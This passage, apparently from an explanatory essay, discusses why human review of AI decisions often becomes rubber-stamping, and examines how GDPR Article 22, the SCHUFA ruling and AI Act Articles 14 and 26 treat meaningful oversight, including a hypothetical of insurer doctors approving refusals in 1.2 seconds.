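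Authority to stop the work is not enough by itself. The people who listened to heart sounds could always overrule the AI, but often failed to. Assemblers at NUMMI had the cord, but they also had a leader who came when they pulled it and a promise that no one would lose their job for reporting problems.

A remedy can also be wrong for a particular reviewer. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes reviewers who have too much to check from those who have too little to keep them alert. The first group needs limits on how many AI systems one person supervises, and time away from checking. The second needs practice at the original task and contact with colleagues. Extra practice would only add to an overloaded reviewer's workload.

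Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. A company may plant errors to find out when people need a break, then use the scores to decide whom to fire. Reviewers who know this have a reason to reject anything that looks like a test.

### What European law requires of reviewers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

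Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee merely sign each decision. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

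The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in a discussion paper that offers no legal interpretation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is police in Durham, England, who had the final say on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme but often followed an algorithm's risk score.

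The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that mark exams, screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop these systems. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

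Article 26 requires these people to have competence and training, although Hallsworth writes that the Act does not address whether they will have the necessary skills. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum workload or a catch rate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

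If a European insurer's doctors refused claims as Cigna's did, in 1.2 seconds each and without opening the file, Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to refusals that significantly affected patients, even though a doctor had signed them. The insurer would need to qualify for one of the article's exceptions and meet stricter conditions because the decisions use health data.

The insurer would have a better chance of defending the arrangement under the AI Act, assuming the system counted as high-risk. Its doctors would be qualified and have formal authority to overrule the software, which might well have a stop button. The dispute would be about whether a doctor with 1.2 seconds has the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The doctors would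 fail that standard, but the Act does not require anyone to measure whether oversight reduces harm.

Human review that approves AI outputs without really checking them should not satisfy either law, but a regulator would have to prove that this was happening. The Act's logging rules do not guarantee a record of how long reviewers spent on each case, what they opened or how often they caught errors.
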